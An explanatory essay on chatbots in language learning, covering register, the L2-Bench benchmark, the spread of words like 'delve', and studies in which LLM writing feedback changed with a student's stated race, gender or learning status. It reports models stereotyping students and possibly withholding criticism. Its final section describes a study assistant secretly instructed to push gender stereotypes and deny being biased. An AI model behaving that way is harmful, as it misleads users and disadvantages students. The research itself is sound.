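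The same reasoning applies to German that is correct but unsuitable. Scheinberg and colleagues told their AI to speak informally, which suits a game between students. A learner who practised only with such a partner would be prepared to use the familiar *du* in a job interview, where the formal *Sie* is expected, and no grammar check would flag it.

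## The register and vocabulary that chatbots model

"Kannst du mir sagen, wann das Gespräch anfängt?" and "Können Sie mir sagen, wann das Gespräch anfängt?" both mean "Can you tell me when the interview starts?", and both are correct German. But a job applicant may well seem rude using the first, informal version with a receptionist at a bank, and a student will seem oddly stiff using the second, formal one with another student at a party.

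The choice of register depends on the listener, the place and the purpose, and linguists call the rules for making it sociolinguistic norms. German-speaking adults who don't know each other usually begin with *Sie*, while friends, relatives and students say *du*. The older or more senior person normally proposes the switch to *du*, but some companies use *du* with everybody, including applicants.

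English has no separate formal "you", so its speakers show politeness by adjusting the strength of a request. "Send me the notes" is fine between flatmates, but a professor would expect something closer to "I was wondering whether you could send me the notes". *Generative AI, Pragmatics, and Authenticity in Second Language Learning* (Godwin-Jones, 2024) lists three things that affect the choice: how well the speakers know each other, which of them has more power, and how much the speaker is asking for. All three favour a softer request when a student asks a professor she has never met for a reference by tomorrow. A flatmate who hears the longest form, however, may suspect sarcasm.

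A learner outside the community is unlikely to notice that she has chosen the wrong pronoun, because dictionaries and grammar checkers accept both *du* and *Sie*, and most people who could correct her don't. The receptionist answers her question but thinks a little less of her, and if she doesn't get the job, nobody will tell her that the pronoun was part of the reason.

### What a chatbot knows about the listener

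Godwin-Jones separates knowing polite forms from judging when to use them. He thinks an LLM can learn the forms, such as the usual phrases for an apology, because its training text is full of them. He doubts that it can learn the judgement, which people acquire by living among others and seeing how they react. The studies he reviews found ChatGPT too polite, too formal and too wordy. One found that it had difficulty even with the forms in Korean, which marks rank with honorifics. In another study, AI models interpreted about 60% of implied meanings correctly, compared with 86% for humans.

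His conclusion that AI cannot handle such nuances is too strong. Most of this evidence comes from models several years old, and the study of implied meanings found that extra training or step-by-step reasoning helped considerably. We also can't judge how well a model can do something just from the way it learned it.

His better argument is that a chatbot's reply depends on what it has been told about the situation. In a role-play study he describes, ChatGPT handled most situations about as well as people did, but the researchers had given it hints that the human participants didn't get. For an apology, they told it to write as if one speaker felt sorry and the other was annoyed. A person can often see that a friend is annoyed, but a text chatbot has only what the learner types. A learner who doesn't know that age and rank matter in German has no reason to mention them.

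Using the wrong register with a chatbot also lacks the social consequences it can have with a person. Some researchers recommend chatbots as a source of "authentic" conversation, a term for which one review distinguishes seven meanings in language teaching. Godwin-Jones favours a definition based on interaction, in which an exchange is authentic if it resembles real communication with a real purpose. By that standard, a chatbot playing a bank manager is a poor substitute for one. It has no feelings to hurt, and unless instructed otherwise, it will probably give a friendly answer to a learner who calls it by the informal *du*, so the learner picks up the wrong habit from a conversation that seemed to go well.

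### Six things to look for in feedback

A learner could instead ask a chatbot to correct her writing. Suppose a German speaker drafts this letter to an employer: "Hi guys, yesterday I have seen your advert and I'd love to chat." Knight, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Ceci n'est pas une explication*, set out six dimensions of good feedback on language, which apply to her letter as follows:

- **Diagnostic accuracy:** the grammatical problem is the tense, since English needs "I saw" after "yesterday".
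- **Awareness of appropriacy:** "Hi guys" and "love to chat" are too casual for most job applications.
- **Causes of error:** German uses "habe gesehen", literally "have seen", for finished events, and she has carried this over.
- **Prioritisation:** the greeting will cost her more than a missing comma, so it should come first.
- **Guidance for improvement:** she needs something that will help with the next letter as well as this one.
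- **Self-regulation:** the tutor could ask her to look for the same mistake elsewhere in her writing.

A chatbot that corrects a learner's formal letter but ignores register will return a sentence like "Hi guys, I saw your advert yesterday and I'd love to chat." The sentence contains no errors, so the learner will reasonably conclude that the letter is ready to send. A teacher who checks the feedback for false corrections won't find any.

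Knight and colleagues describe several other failures that learners, and often teachers, find hard to detect. A system may correct so many small things that the learner can't tell which ones matter, or it may correct a sentence without giving a reason. It may also confidently give one cause for an error when several are possible. For example, a learner who gets a past tense wrong may not know the verb form or may have misunderstood when to use it, and these problems call for different exercises. Knight and colleagues report seeing such patterns in an early evaluation of leading models, but they give no counts, so their list is only a guide to what might go wrong.

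### L2-Bench

The six dimensions come from the work on L2-Bench, a test of how well AI models do the jobs of language teachers and course designers. A team mostly from Oxford University Press built the test, and Edgell, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) report the results in *L2-Bench*. The team divided these jobs into 12 competencies, including planning lessons, giving feedback and acting as a conversation partner. They produced 1,000 tasks, each with one request and one reply. AI models drafted the tasks, marking criteria and reference answers, and language-teaching experts revised them.

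Each criterion is pass or fail and has a weight of up to 10 points, or a negative weight if it describes something that a reply should avoid. The score for a task is

(points for criteria met − penalties) / (total points available).

Another AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, did the marking. This table shows percentage scores for five of the nine models tested:

| Model | All 1,000 tasks | 267 hardest tasks | Tasks in which a learner asks |
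|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.5 | 73.4 | 81.5 |
| GPT 5.4 | 84.1 | 71.6 | 78.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.4 | 69.9 | 82.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.7 | 68.5 | 80.9 |
| Qwen3 32B | 65.8 | 53.3 | 72.0 |

Scores drop on the hardest tasks partly because Edgell and colleagues defined these as the tasks on which the top three models all scored below 80%. The last column, which covers the tasks where a learner asks the question, is more relevant to someone studying alone. These make up only about 9% of the tasks, and the two highest-ranked models do worse on them than they do overall.

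All nine models were relatively good at planning lessons and activities, and weaker at giving feedback, judging a student's performance and holding a conversation. The conversation scores are hard to interpret because a single reply can't show how a model performs as a conversation develops. One of the shared criteria is also that the partner responds without too much delay, which a marker can't judge from a written answer.

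These scores also provide little information about register. Feedback tasks in the published benchmark share six criteria, which are different from the six dimensions. They cover identifying the likely cause of an error, choosing what to correct, explaining that choice, offering explanations or hints, suggesting exercises and mentioning something the learner did well. None requires the model to notice that a letter is too casual. Other criteria check whether the model's own reply suits the learner's age, level and purpose. A model gets credit for noticing the learner's register only if the criteria written for that task include it.

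Even then, a miss may cost little. The six shared criteria are worth 35 points, and using language at the learner's level is worth 9. If a task about the job application had these and one special criterion, worth 8 points, for noticing the casual tone, a model that met everything else would score

44 / 52 ≈ 85%.

This is almost exactly the best model's average. A model could therefore score 85% overall whether it gives good feedback on register or none at all.

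### How far the marks can be trusted

To check the benchmark, Edgell and colleagues recruited 221 practitioners from 45 countries, most with more than ten years' experience in education. On a five-point scale, they rated the realism of the tasks at 4.42 on average and the adequacy of the marking criteria at 4.18. *Towards an Evaluation Methodology for AI in Second Language Education* (Edgell, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier trial with 39 raters, which produced lower ratings on both measures and poor agreement between raters.

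Agreement remained a problem in the larger study. When practitioners marked replies, they gave the same verdict on a criterion 89.8% of the time, which sounds high. But they passed nearly everything, and people who pass nearly everything will often agree by luck. Krippendorff's α corrects for this by comparing the observed disagreement with the disagreement expected from chance:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement).

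Here α was 0.362, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The expected disagreement is therefore 0.102 / 0.638 ≈ 0.16, so the practitioners would have agreed about 84% of the time by chance alone. Edgell and colleagues attribute the disagreement to teachers applying different standards to a subjective task. That is probably true, but it also means that experts often disagree about which replies should fail, so a learner working alone can hardly be expected to know.

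Practitioners also compared the reference answers with replies by Claude Sonnet 4.6 without knowing which was which. They preferred the reference answer 51.3% of the time overall and 54% of the time on feedback tasks, neither of which was significantly different from chance. The model's replies may have been as good as the reference answers, but that would be less impressive because AI models had drafted those too. The only clear preference was on tasks about learners' emotions, where practitioners chose the reference answer 64% of the time.

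### Sentences with nothing wrong except the register

Šekrst and Kovačić (2026), in *Clause Encounters of the Third Kind*, tested register more directly. They built 20 sentences from mistakes that university biotechnology students had made in their English homework. Fifteen contained grammatical errors. The other five were grammatical but used everyday phrases where a biotechnologist would expect a technical term, for example "heart and blood vessel diseases" instead of "cardiovascular diseases".

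The researchers asked GPT, Claude and Gemini models to find, correct and explain every error. The models detected 21% of the problems with terminology. When the prompt also named the discipline, the topic and the expected register, they detected 89%.

The models could evidently produce the technical terms but didn't apply them until someone gave them the context. This is partly excusable, because "heart and blood vessel diseases" is good English in a leaflet for patients, where replacing it would make the text worse. Five sentences from one field are too few to give a reliable rate for other kinds of writing, and telling a model which register to expect comes close to telling it what to look for.

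Still, the gap is large, and it fits the role-play study in which ChatGPT needed information about how the speakers felt. A learner can get much better feedback by adding "this is for a lab report" or "this is to a manager I have never met", but she has to know that the reader matters. Someone who thinks of English as a set of grammar rules will paste in her text, ask whether it is correct and get an accurate answer about the grammar, without learning whether the text suits its reader.

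### From chatbots into speech

Chatbots also have favourite words. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, a paper they updated in 2026, had GPT models polish thousands of texts that people had written before ChatGPT existed. They then scored each word by comparing how often it occurred before and after the editing:

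score = log [odds of the word in the edited texts / odds of the word in the originals].

"Delve" came at or near the top for the early models, along with words such as "showcase", "boast", "intricacies" and "meticulous".

These words soon spread through scientific writing, but speech is better evidence because a writer can paste in a sentence without adopting its vocabulary. Yakura and colleagues found the same pattern in 360,445 academic talks on YouTube, though speakers often read such talks from notes that a chatbot may have edited. The researchers therefore also studied podcasts, keeping 824,634 episodes (737,083 hours) in which at least two people took turns and an audio classifier judged the speech to be spontaneous.

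To estimate how common "delve" would have been without ChatGPT, they used a method called synthetic control. They took words that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids, left out close synonyms of "delve", and blended the rest to match its use in the years before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. If wⱼ is the weight of word j, and the weights are never negative and add up to 1, the estimated effect in a given month is

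(share of episodes with "delve") − Σⱼ wⱼ × (share of episodes with word j).

Any general change in podcasts, such as longer episodes, should also have changed the blend, so the researchers attribute the remaining difference to ChatGPT. The table shows this difference as a percentage of the expected level.

| Podcasts | 13–18 months after release | Last six months of data, to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
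| Science and technology | +44% | −15% |
| Education | +32% | −11% |
| Business | +31% | −30% |
| Sample of all categories | +9% | −35% |

The early rise in science and technology is the firmest result, with a 95% confidence interval of 22% to 63%. Use of "delve" in sports podcasts fell by 7% over the same period, which makes sense if the word spread from people who read a lot of ChatGPT's prose. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common in science and technology podcasts and eight less common. When the researchers repeated the analysis with each of 28 earlier dates as the release date, they found no such effect.

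Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025) are more cautious in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*. They analysed 22.1 million words from 17 science and technology podcasts, with half the episodes from before 2022 and half from after. The frequency of 20 words that the literature associates with AI rose by a weighted average of about 23%, while that of 87 of their synonyms rose by about 3%, which was not significant. But two of the AI-associated words, "realm" and "crucial", became significantly less common, and the rise in "align" may only reflect more talk about aligning AI with human values.

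"Delve" itself rose by 47%, close to the larger study's estimate, but the increase was not statistically significant. Anderson and colleagues had far less data, and their frequencies imply only about 30 uses of "delve" before 2022 and 50 after. Lex Fridman's programme also supplied 21% of the words from the earlier period and 31% from the later one, so his and his guests' habits could have shifted the results.

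Anderson and colleagues leave the cause open. They point out that many of the words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT, and that nobody can observe how usage would have changed without it. The synthetic control tries to estimate that change, and together with the earlier dates it makes a coincidence unlikely. Neither study shows how the words reached the speakers. A podcaster may have picked up "delve" from ChatGPT, from a colleague's edited report or from another podcaster.

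### Mugs and cups

An experiment by Yakura and colleagues shows that direct contact with a chatbot can be enough to change people's word choice. The researchers had 496 native English speakers play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot they had secretly set to use a particular word for certain things, such as "mug" instead of "cup". They randomly chose which of the two words each participant would see, so the shared pictures can't explain the results, as they might in the study of German learners who reused a voice chatbot's grammar.

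During the game, participants used the chatbot's word in 61% of their spoken descriptions and the other word in 17%. They then did three minutes of arithmetic and pattern-matching before describing new pictures without a chatbot. They still used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the other word 23% of the time. Only 15 of the 496 participants said they had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary.

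Yakura and colleagues call this entrenchment, a strong term for an effect they measured minutes later in a single session. The participants already knew both words, and "mug" is no worse than "cup". A learner who knows only "cup" would gain a word from the same exchange. But she would be just as unlikely to notice if the chatbot's word were old-fashioned, pompous or unusual among the people she wants to talk to.

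### Why "delve" fell

The use of "delve" in podcasts peaked around the middle of 2024 and then declined. At about that time, newspapers and social media made the word famous as a sign of ChatGPT's writing, and OpenAI gave users of the free version a new model, GPT-4o. Later OpenAI models stopped favouring the word and even removed it from texts they edited.

The change of model could explain why speakers stopped picking up "delve", but it less easily explains why they now use the word less than they would have if ChatGPT had never existed. They are more likely to be avoiding it because they don't want to sound like a chatbot than because they are copying the newer models, which also avoid it. Yakura and colleagues found that people did not generally cut back on words that ChatGPT disfavours. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", which never became as notorious as "delve", remained more common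 than expected.

Scientists seem to have reacted in the same way. Anderson and colleagues report that in abstracts on PubMed, a database of medical research, "delve" fell from about 22 uses per million words in 2024 to about 15 in early 2025. They call this the "delve-pushback" and suggest that the word now carries some stigma, though they say they can only speculate about the reasons.

People who follow English-language media could see "delve" going out of fashion and stop using it. A student in another country who learned it from ChatGPT in 2023 as an elegant alternative to "look into" may still be using it in applications. The dictionary definition hasn't changed, but readers may now suspect that she didn't write them herself. Yakura and colleagues raise this risk particularly for non-native speakers, who otherwise have much to gain from help with formal English.

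### Whose English

Whether a phrase is appropriate depends on which community's norms are used to judge it. Chatbots mostly apply the norms of standard English, as educated British or American writers use it.

For speakers of other varieties, this can make their ordinary language look like a mistake. In African American Vernacular English (AAVE), "she be working" means that she works regularly, not that she is working right now. A writing tool that changes it to "she is working" replaces a grammatical sentence with one that means something else.

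In *Should AI Mimic People?*, Basoah, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 Black American users of tools such as Grammarly and ChatGPT and watched them write with AI help. Participants said the tools didn't recognise common names and expressions from their communities, and they found some of the corrections hurtful and alienating. Several felt the technology "wasn't built for us". But they were also uncomfortable when a chatbot tried to write African American Vernacular English. They felt it was making assumptions about them and wondered where those assumptions came from.

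Only 13 people were interviewed, and ten of them had at least a bachelor's degree. The interviewers had also asked participants to describe Black American culture before asking whether the tools suited it, which may have encouraged them to think of mismatches. The interviews show what the problem is like for some people but not how common it is. These participants also knew their own variety well enough to recognise a bad correction, while a foreign learner who gets the same one will assume that "she be working" is wrong.

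The norms affect style and content as well as grammar. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2025), 118 people in India and the United States wrote about topics connected with their cultures, with and without AI suggestions. The suggestions moved the Indian participants' writing towards Western styles and improved efficiency more for the Americans. A suggestion appears while the writer is still deciding what to say, so it can replace her own idea before she has put it into words.

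Godwin-Jones describes researchers who proposed using AI output to show Japanese learners of Chinese how to be more direct. He sees this as advice to behave more like Westerners. Directness may well be useful to some of these learners, but they should know whose habit they are copying. He also mentions that learners sometimes understand a norm and decide not to follow it. Someone from an egalitarian society may dislike the forms of deference customary in another language and prefer to sound like a foreigner.

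A good reply to these worries is that many learners want standard forms. People often study English to pass an exam, get a job or publish a paper, and examiners, employers and editors mostly expect the standard language. A tutor that withheld it out of respect for a learner's background would not help her. Many participants in the study by Basoah and colleagues said that the tools improved their writing and helped them appear more professional, even though they disliked some of the corrections.

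This reply justifies teaching standard English but not presenting it as the only correct kind. A nurse from Manila who is moving to Chicago needs American English for her licensing exam. A salesman in Mumbai who writes mostly to other Indians may only sound distant if he adopts the style of an American office. A tutor could serve both by asking who will read the text, and by saying "an American employer would find this too casual" instead of "this is wrong". L2-Bench is not yet much help in finding such tutors, because its tasks, though set in 121 countries, teach only British or American English.

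## Writing feedback that changed with the student's stated identity

A chatbot gives better feedback on register when told who will read a text, but being told who wrote it can make the feedback worse. In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) asked four LLMs to comment on the same school essays and changed only a short description of the student. The comments changed with the description, often in line with familiar stereotypes.

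### Thirteen versions of one request

American eighth-graders, who are usually 13 or 14, wrote the 600 essays, which came from a public collection of student writing called PERSUADE. Half were letters to a school principal about compulsory community service. The other half used an article to argue that a hill on Mars that looks like a face formed naturally.

Tan and colleagues told each LLM to act as a middle-school English teacher and write comments that would "best address the student's needs". Twelve versions of the prompt added a sentence about the student's race, gender, achievement, motivation, learning disability or English language learner status, such as "The student is Hispanic / Latino." A baseline version added nothing. GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo and two Llama models each commented on every essay 13 times, once per version, producing 31,200 sets of comments in total.

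The essays were identical, so writing quality can't explain a difference in feedback between two labels. LLMs' answers to the same request also vary somewhat, but this variation should mostly average out over 600 essays.

### Finding the words that differ

The researchers compared how often each word appeared under two labels: Black, Hispanic and Asian with White, female with male, low with high achievement, and unmotivated with motivated. They compared the labels for English learners and students with a learning disability with the baseline.

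Suppose a word occurs a times among A words of feedback under one label, and b times among B words under the other. The log-odds ratio is

δ = log [(a + p) / (A + P − a − p)] − log [(b + p) / (B + P − b − p)].

Here p and P are the prior. They act as extra occurrences of the word and extra words of text, added equally to both sides and based on the two sets of feedback combined. This pulls δ towards zero. Dividing by the approximate standard error gives

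z = δ / √[1/(a + p) + 1/(b + p)].

For example, suppose "powerful" occurs 90 times in 100,000 words under one label and 30 times in 100,000 under the other. With a prior equal to the combined counts, p is 120 and z is about 3.1. A word that occurs three times under one label and once under the other has the same ratio, but its z is only about 0.6, because with so few occurrences the difference could easily be luck.

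Tan and colleagues kept words that occurred at least 30 times and had a z-score above 1.96 or below −1.96, the usual 5% cut-off. Among thousands of words, some will pass that test by chance, so they also required each word to pass for more than one model. They then removed words about the essay topics, merged near-synonyms and took the 20 highest-scoring words for each label.

### What the models wrote

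For students labelled Black, the distinctive words in the feedback included "powerful", "experience", "systemic" and "excellent". GPT-4o wrote to one of them, "Your personal story is powerful!" For students labelled Hispanic, the words included "English", "vocabulary", "family" and "formal", and the comments focused on correct language. For students labelled Asian, they included "respect" and "academic", and GPT-4o advised one student to capitalise "I" to show self-respect.

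The models gave girls more affectionate feedback, such as "I love your confidence in expressing your opinion!", and talked more about empathy. When a student was labeled "White", the models commented more on claims, evidence and counterarguments. They were also more likely to tell White students to avoid the first person, while they encouraged Black students to write about their own lives.

The researchers measured these shifts by calculating the percentage of words in a set of comments that came from a label's list of 20, leaving out topic words and very common words like "the". The table adds their estimated effects to the baseline averages.

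| Label whose 20 words are counted | No label | With this label | With the contrasting label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 1.0% | 2.9% | 1.4% (White) |
| Hispanic | 1.7% | 3.7% | 2.0% (White) |
| Asian | 2.4% | 3.9% | 2.8% (White) |
| Female | 6.1% | 6.7% | 5.7% (male) |
| English language learner | 4.9% | 8.7% | – |
| Learning disability | 3.3% | 6.6% | – |
| Low achievement | 10.6% | 13.0% | 6.4% (high) |
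| Unmotivated | 5.8% | 10.1% | 6.8% (motivated) |

The label "Black" raised the share of words on the "Black" list by 180%, while "female" added less than one word in a hundred. Even the label "White" made the words on the "Black" list about a third more common, so mentioning any race seems to bring out some of this language.

When a student had no label, the feedback was closer to what students labeled low achievers got than to what those labeled high achievers got. Tan told The Hechinger Report that this default feedback was rather discouraging and focused on corrections.

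The measure somewhat overstates the result. Tan and colleagues chose the 20 words because they were common in the feedback given under the label, then measured them in that same feedback, so some increase was almost guaranteed. Choosing the words from one assignment and counting them in the other would have been stricter. The researchers did compare the word lists for the two assignments, which overlapped by 63 to 72% for learning needs and motivation but only by 24 to 38% for race and gender, although many of the unmatched words were near-synonyms.

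The wording of the racial and gender stereotypes therefore depends a good deal on the topic. A letter about community service gives a model more opportunities to mention family or leadership than an essay about Mars does. But stereotypes also appeared in feedback on the Mars essays. GPT-3.5 told one student labelled Hispanic that their "cultural background may shape how you view this discovery".

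### Too much praise and too little criticism

Tan and colleagues connect their results with two biases known from human teachers. Rutgers' *Are Some Teachers Hurting Students With Too Much Praise?* describes a study led by psychologist Kent Harber, in which 113 white teachers commented on a poorly written essay. They gave more praise and less criticism if they thought the author was Black or Latino, a pattern called positive feedback bias. When teachers thought the author was Black, only those who lacked support from colleagues and administrators showed this bias.

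In *The feedback withholding bias*, Croft (2011) had people highlight good and bad passages in an essay attributed to a Black or White student. They highlighted as much good writing for both, but less bad writing for the Black student. This bias was strongest among people who wanted to avoid prejudice mainly because of what others would think.

Tan thinks the models picked up such habits from human text, which is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test where the habits came from. Developers also train models to avoid giving offence, which could produce similar caution about criticising some groups.

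The evidence for withheld criticism is also indirect. The researchers counted words, so a lower share for "evidence" or "unclear" could partly reflect added praise and remarks about culture. Counting the comments that criticise an argument would show whether some students received less criticism.

The results for Black students also don't fit one of the paper's conclusions, that feedback for Black, Hispanic and Asian students and English learners assumed weak English. "Polished" was on the list for Black students, but "spelling", "grammar" and "correct" were more common in feedback for White students. The conclusion fits Hispanic students and English learners much better.

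If the models do criticise some students' arguments less, those students miss out on useful criticism. The Hechinger Report quotes Tanya Baker of the National Writing Project, who worries that Black and Hispanic students might not be "pushed to learn". But no student read the feedback in this experiment, so the experiment can't show whether anyone wrote worse essays or came to expect less of themselves.

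### When the model only has a name

Because few teachers will type a student's race into a chatbot, Tan and colleagues also tried names associated with particular groups, such as Lakisha, Juan and Emily. Feedback to students with Black names used more words from the "Black" list. Names that were not white or not male slightly raised the share of words typical of feedback to unmotivated students and those with learning disabilities. These effects were smaller, less consistent and often noisy.

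The full labels are still realistic in some settings. School databases often hold a student's grades, language status and disability records, and an AI tool connected to them may receive this information without the teacher typing it. But the experiment probably overstates what happens in ordinary use. Asking a model to address a student's needs, and then telling it only that the student is Asian, suggests that this should affect the feedback.

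### Why one student cannot tell

A girl who reads warm praise for her confidence from her teacher's software has no reason to object. A Hispanic student who is told to capitalise "I" can look up the rule and confirm that the advice is right, but he can't see the comment about his second argument that he would have received if his stated identity had been different.

Suppose a set of comments contains 100 countable words. By the figures in the table, about three of them will be from the "Black" list if the student is labelled Black, and one or two if the student is labelled White. The chance of finding exactly two is about the same in both cases (23% and 24%, if the words occur independently), so even a student who had the list could not tell from those two words which label was used.

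In 100 sets of comments, the totals would be about 290 and 140, a difference that is easy to see. Reliably detecting the smaller difference between girls and boys would take somewhat more than 100 sets under each label, and probably even more in practice, because words tend to cluster.

Friends who compare their feedback will also have trouble telling whether it depended on their stated identities, because they wrote different essays. If Maria's comments are about grammar and Emma's are about evidence, Maria may have made more grammatical mistakes.

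### Newer models

The four models are now old, and tests of newer ones give mixed results. The closest comparison, *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics* (Du, Borchers and Cukurova, 2025), had six models comment on 600 student essays. The prompt described the author as John from a boys' school, Emily from a girls' school or Alex from a mixed one. The researchers converted each set of comments into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured the distances between the lists.

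The student's stated gender had a small effect on GPT-5 mini (d ≈ 0.2), a medium one on GPT-4o mini (about 0.6) and a large one on Llama-3-8B (about 1.1). It had no detectable effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro or two DeepSeek models. These distances measure how much the comments differ, not whether they are worse, and repeating the name Emily in a comment could increase them.

Du and colleagues also report that boys got more freedom and girls more orders. In a small sample from GPT-4o mini, their score for phrases such as "you could explore" was 28 for boys, 27.1 for girls and 25.5 for Alex, whose gender was unstated. This is weak evidence, because the gap between boys and girls is smaller than the gap between girls and Alex.

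When the researchers instead replaced male words with female ones inside the essays, feedback from all six models shifted. Replacing female words with male ones had no clear effect. But some of these changes also altered what the essay was about. "Seagoing Cowboys", the name of a programme students had written about, became "Seagoing Cowgirls", and the feedback repeated the new name.

*EduFair-Bench* (Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI tutors, including GPT-5-mini, in conversations about maths, physics and chemistry with a simulated student. Telling the tutor the student's first language or immigration background changed its teaching more than telling it the student's gender or family income. More capable models were not consistently fairer. A small Llama model hardly reacted to explicit labels, but in physics it reacted strongly to names.

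Zhao and colleagues report average effects without their sign, so the averages don't show which group got better teaching. Ignoring the sign also prevents chance differences from canceling out. If only 50 pairs of conversations differed on some measure, luck alone would produce an average effect above 0.1, the size the researchers treat as meaningful. A larger average, such as the 0.28 for one DeepSeek model when the student's first language varied in physics conversations, is more convincing than the many values just above 0.1.

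A more encouraging result comes from school counselling. Adamczyk, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models*, collected 243,000 multiple-choice judgements about imaginary students from six models. GPT-5.2 was the least biased, and for 13 of 14 groups its judgements did not differ significantly from those about "a student". However, the models answered with single letters, and a model that picks the same letter for every student might still write different comments to each.

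Testing one label at a time may also miss the worst cases. In *Compounding Disadvantage*, Gupta, Patil and colleagues (2026) asked four models, including GPT-4o and GPT-OSS 20B, to explain science and maths problems to students described by several attributes at once. The explanations for the most privileged and most marginalised profiles differed in reading level by up to 2.55 school grades. Reading-level formulas mostly measure the length of words and sentences, so the simpler explanation may sometimes have been the better one. Even so, a student's caste or income is not a good reason to give them a simpler explanation.

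### When a label should matter

A tutor that ignored everything about its students would pass a test like Tan's but might still teach some of them badly. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fairness through Difference Awareness* that fairness sometimes requires treating groups differently. They found that 32 of 37 existing fairness tests for language models reward a model for ignoring group differences. They propose measuring both how often a model recognises a difference that matters and whether it avoids unjustified distinctions.

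Learning needs are the most plausible reason to change feedback based on a student's identity. A student with dyslexia may find two short comments more useful than ten long ones, and a recent immigrant may not know the word "counterargument". A model may not be able to tell either of these things from the essay, though it can find spelling mistakes without being told who the student is.

This suggests that a tutor should adapt its explanations to the student but keep the same standards. An English learner could get the same criticism of her evidence in plainer words. In the experiment, labeling the student an English learner instead led to more feedback on verbs and apostrophes and less on claims and reasoning. It is much harder to think of a reason for comments on an essay about Mars to depend on the author's race.

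Tan (2026), in *The Linguistic Biases in Personalized Automated Writing Feedback*, accepts that a teacher may reasonably start with encouragement or focus on grammar. But the teacher does this because she knows the student, while a model applies the same pattern to every student with the same label. The counselling study supports using specific information. The average bias was 0.19 points on a four-point scale when descriptions were vague, and 0.07 when they included facts such as grades and attendance. One of the six models, DeepSeek Reasoner, did not show this improvement.

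Models may also adapt too little where they should. *Evaluating Feedback Focus and Pedagogical Adaptivity in LLM-Generated Feedback on Student Writing* (2026) compared six LLMs with an expert teacher. Between drafts, the teacher significantly changed how often she used five types of comment. The best model changed three, and some changed none.

### Who could check

Developers are in the best position to test for this because they can see everything their software sends to the model. They could run paired prompts before release and whenever they change the model. Outsiders can't easily do this for them because, according to Tan and colleagues, most companies don't disclose how they prompt their models or what teaching priorities they set.

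A school could run a smaller version by removing the names from 100 old essays and submitting each one under two labels. It should also submit each essay twice unchanged, as Du and colleagues did with 300 of theirs, to see how much the feedback varies when nothing changes. Teachers who don't know the labels could then count the comments on argument, the comments on grammar and the instances of praise. A test of this size would catch large differences but could easily miss one as small as the gap between girls and boys.

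Schools also have power as buyers. In *Our children need more protection from the AI that is teaching them*, Knox (2026) argues that districts should not contract for any AI tool that teaches or assesses children until it passes a bias test. Independent auditors could run such tests if companies gave them access to the finished product, including any data it uses from student records. Zhao and colleagues released their questions and code for this purpose, but warn that a good result does not guarantee that a tutor will be fair to real students.

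Tan recommends that teachers read AI feedback before passing it on. This would catch a comment about "girls like us", which GPT-3.5 did write, but it takes time, and speed is one of the main attractions of these tools. It would also do little to catch missing criticism, because the teacher, like the student, sees only one version of the feedback.

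## Student essays written with a gender-biased assistant

No student read the stereotyped feedback that Tan and colleagues collected, so their experiment could not show whether such language ends up in students' own work. Researchers use the term "bias transfer" for cases where a model's bias appears in text that a person writes with its help.

### An assistant with no bias to pass on

An early test found no transfer of gender bias from the assistant to students' writing. Wambsganss, Su and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling Downstream Gender Bias from Large Language Models*, had 231 students review business plans in German. Of the students, 139 saw next sentences suggested by GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which they could accept by pressing one key. Another 40 wrote without help, and a classroom group of 52 got general writing advice from an older kind of software.

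The researchers looked at which words appeared near male terms such as "brother" and which near female ones. The score for a word w is

log [share of w among words near male terms / share of w among words near female terms].

If "ambitious" makes up 2% of the words near male terms and 1% of those near female terms, its score is log 2, or about 0.69. The five groups' average scores were between −0.10 and 0.12, and LLM suggestions made no significant difference.

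A later paper on the same question objects that this assistant showed no measurable bias, so it had none to transfer. Wambsganss and colleagues give the same explanation themselves. Within GPT-2, words about careers were much closer to male names than to female ones, but the suggestions from all three models had bias scores of almost exactly zero. The online participants reviewed a business plan about ski instruction, which gave them few occasions to stereotype anyone.

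The measure could also have missed a bias, because positive and negative scores cancel out in an average. A review that called men ambitious and women caring might score zero. The study therefore gives no reason to think that students would resist an assistant that did stereotype.

### Matched career plans

In *Contaminated Collaboration*, the paper that raised the objection, Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues (2026) used an assistant they knew was biased. They recruited 123 undergraduates, mostly in their final year, and asked each to write a career plan of at least 200 words for a recent graduate. The plan had to recommend a career and describe the graduate's strengths, preferred way of working and likely difficulties.

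Each of the four biographies had a male and a female version that differed only in the name and pronouns. One described a graduate who had helped flood victims, built a working circuit, counselled new students and started a photography business. Each student saw one version of one biography.

The researchers randomly assigned students to write without AI, with a neutral assistant or with a biased one. Both assistants were Llama 3.3 70B with different hidden instructions. The neutral assistant's instructions were to consider only experience, skills and interests and to avoid stereotypical jobs. The biased assistant's instructions were to treat men as natural leaders and women as naturally supportive, to suggest stereotypical jobs for each, and to deny being biased if asked. Students who had an assistant were required to send it at least three messages, and they worked in a lab where they could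 not use other AI tools.

### Scoring an essay

Agentic language describes people as independent, ambitious or successful, and communal language describes them as warm, cooperative or caring. Stereotypes attach the first to men and the second to women. Hossain and colleagues used a classifier, a small language model trained to sort sentences, to label every sentence as one or the other. An essay's agency score is the share of its sentences that are agentic. The agency gap for a group of students is

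mean score of essays about men − mean score of essays about women.

The second measure, the stereotype congruence rate, is the share of essays that recommend a job stereotypical for the graduate's gender. A job counts as female if women hold more than 60% of such jobs in the United States, and as male if men do. All other jobs are neutral and never count as congruent.

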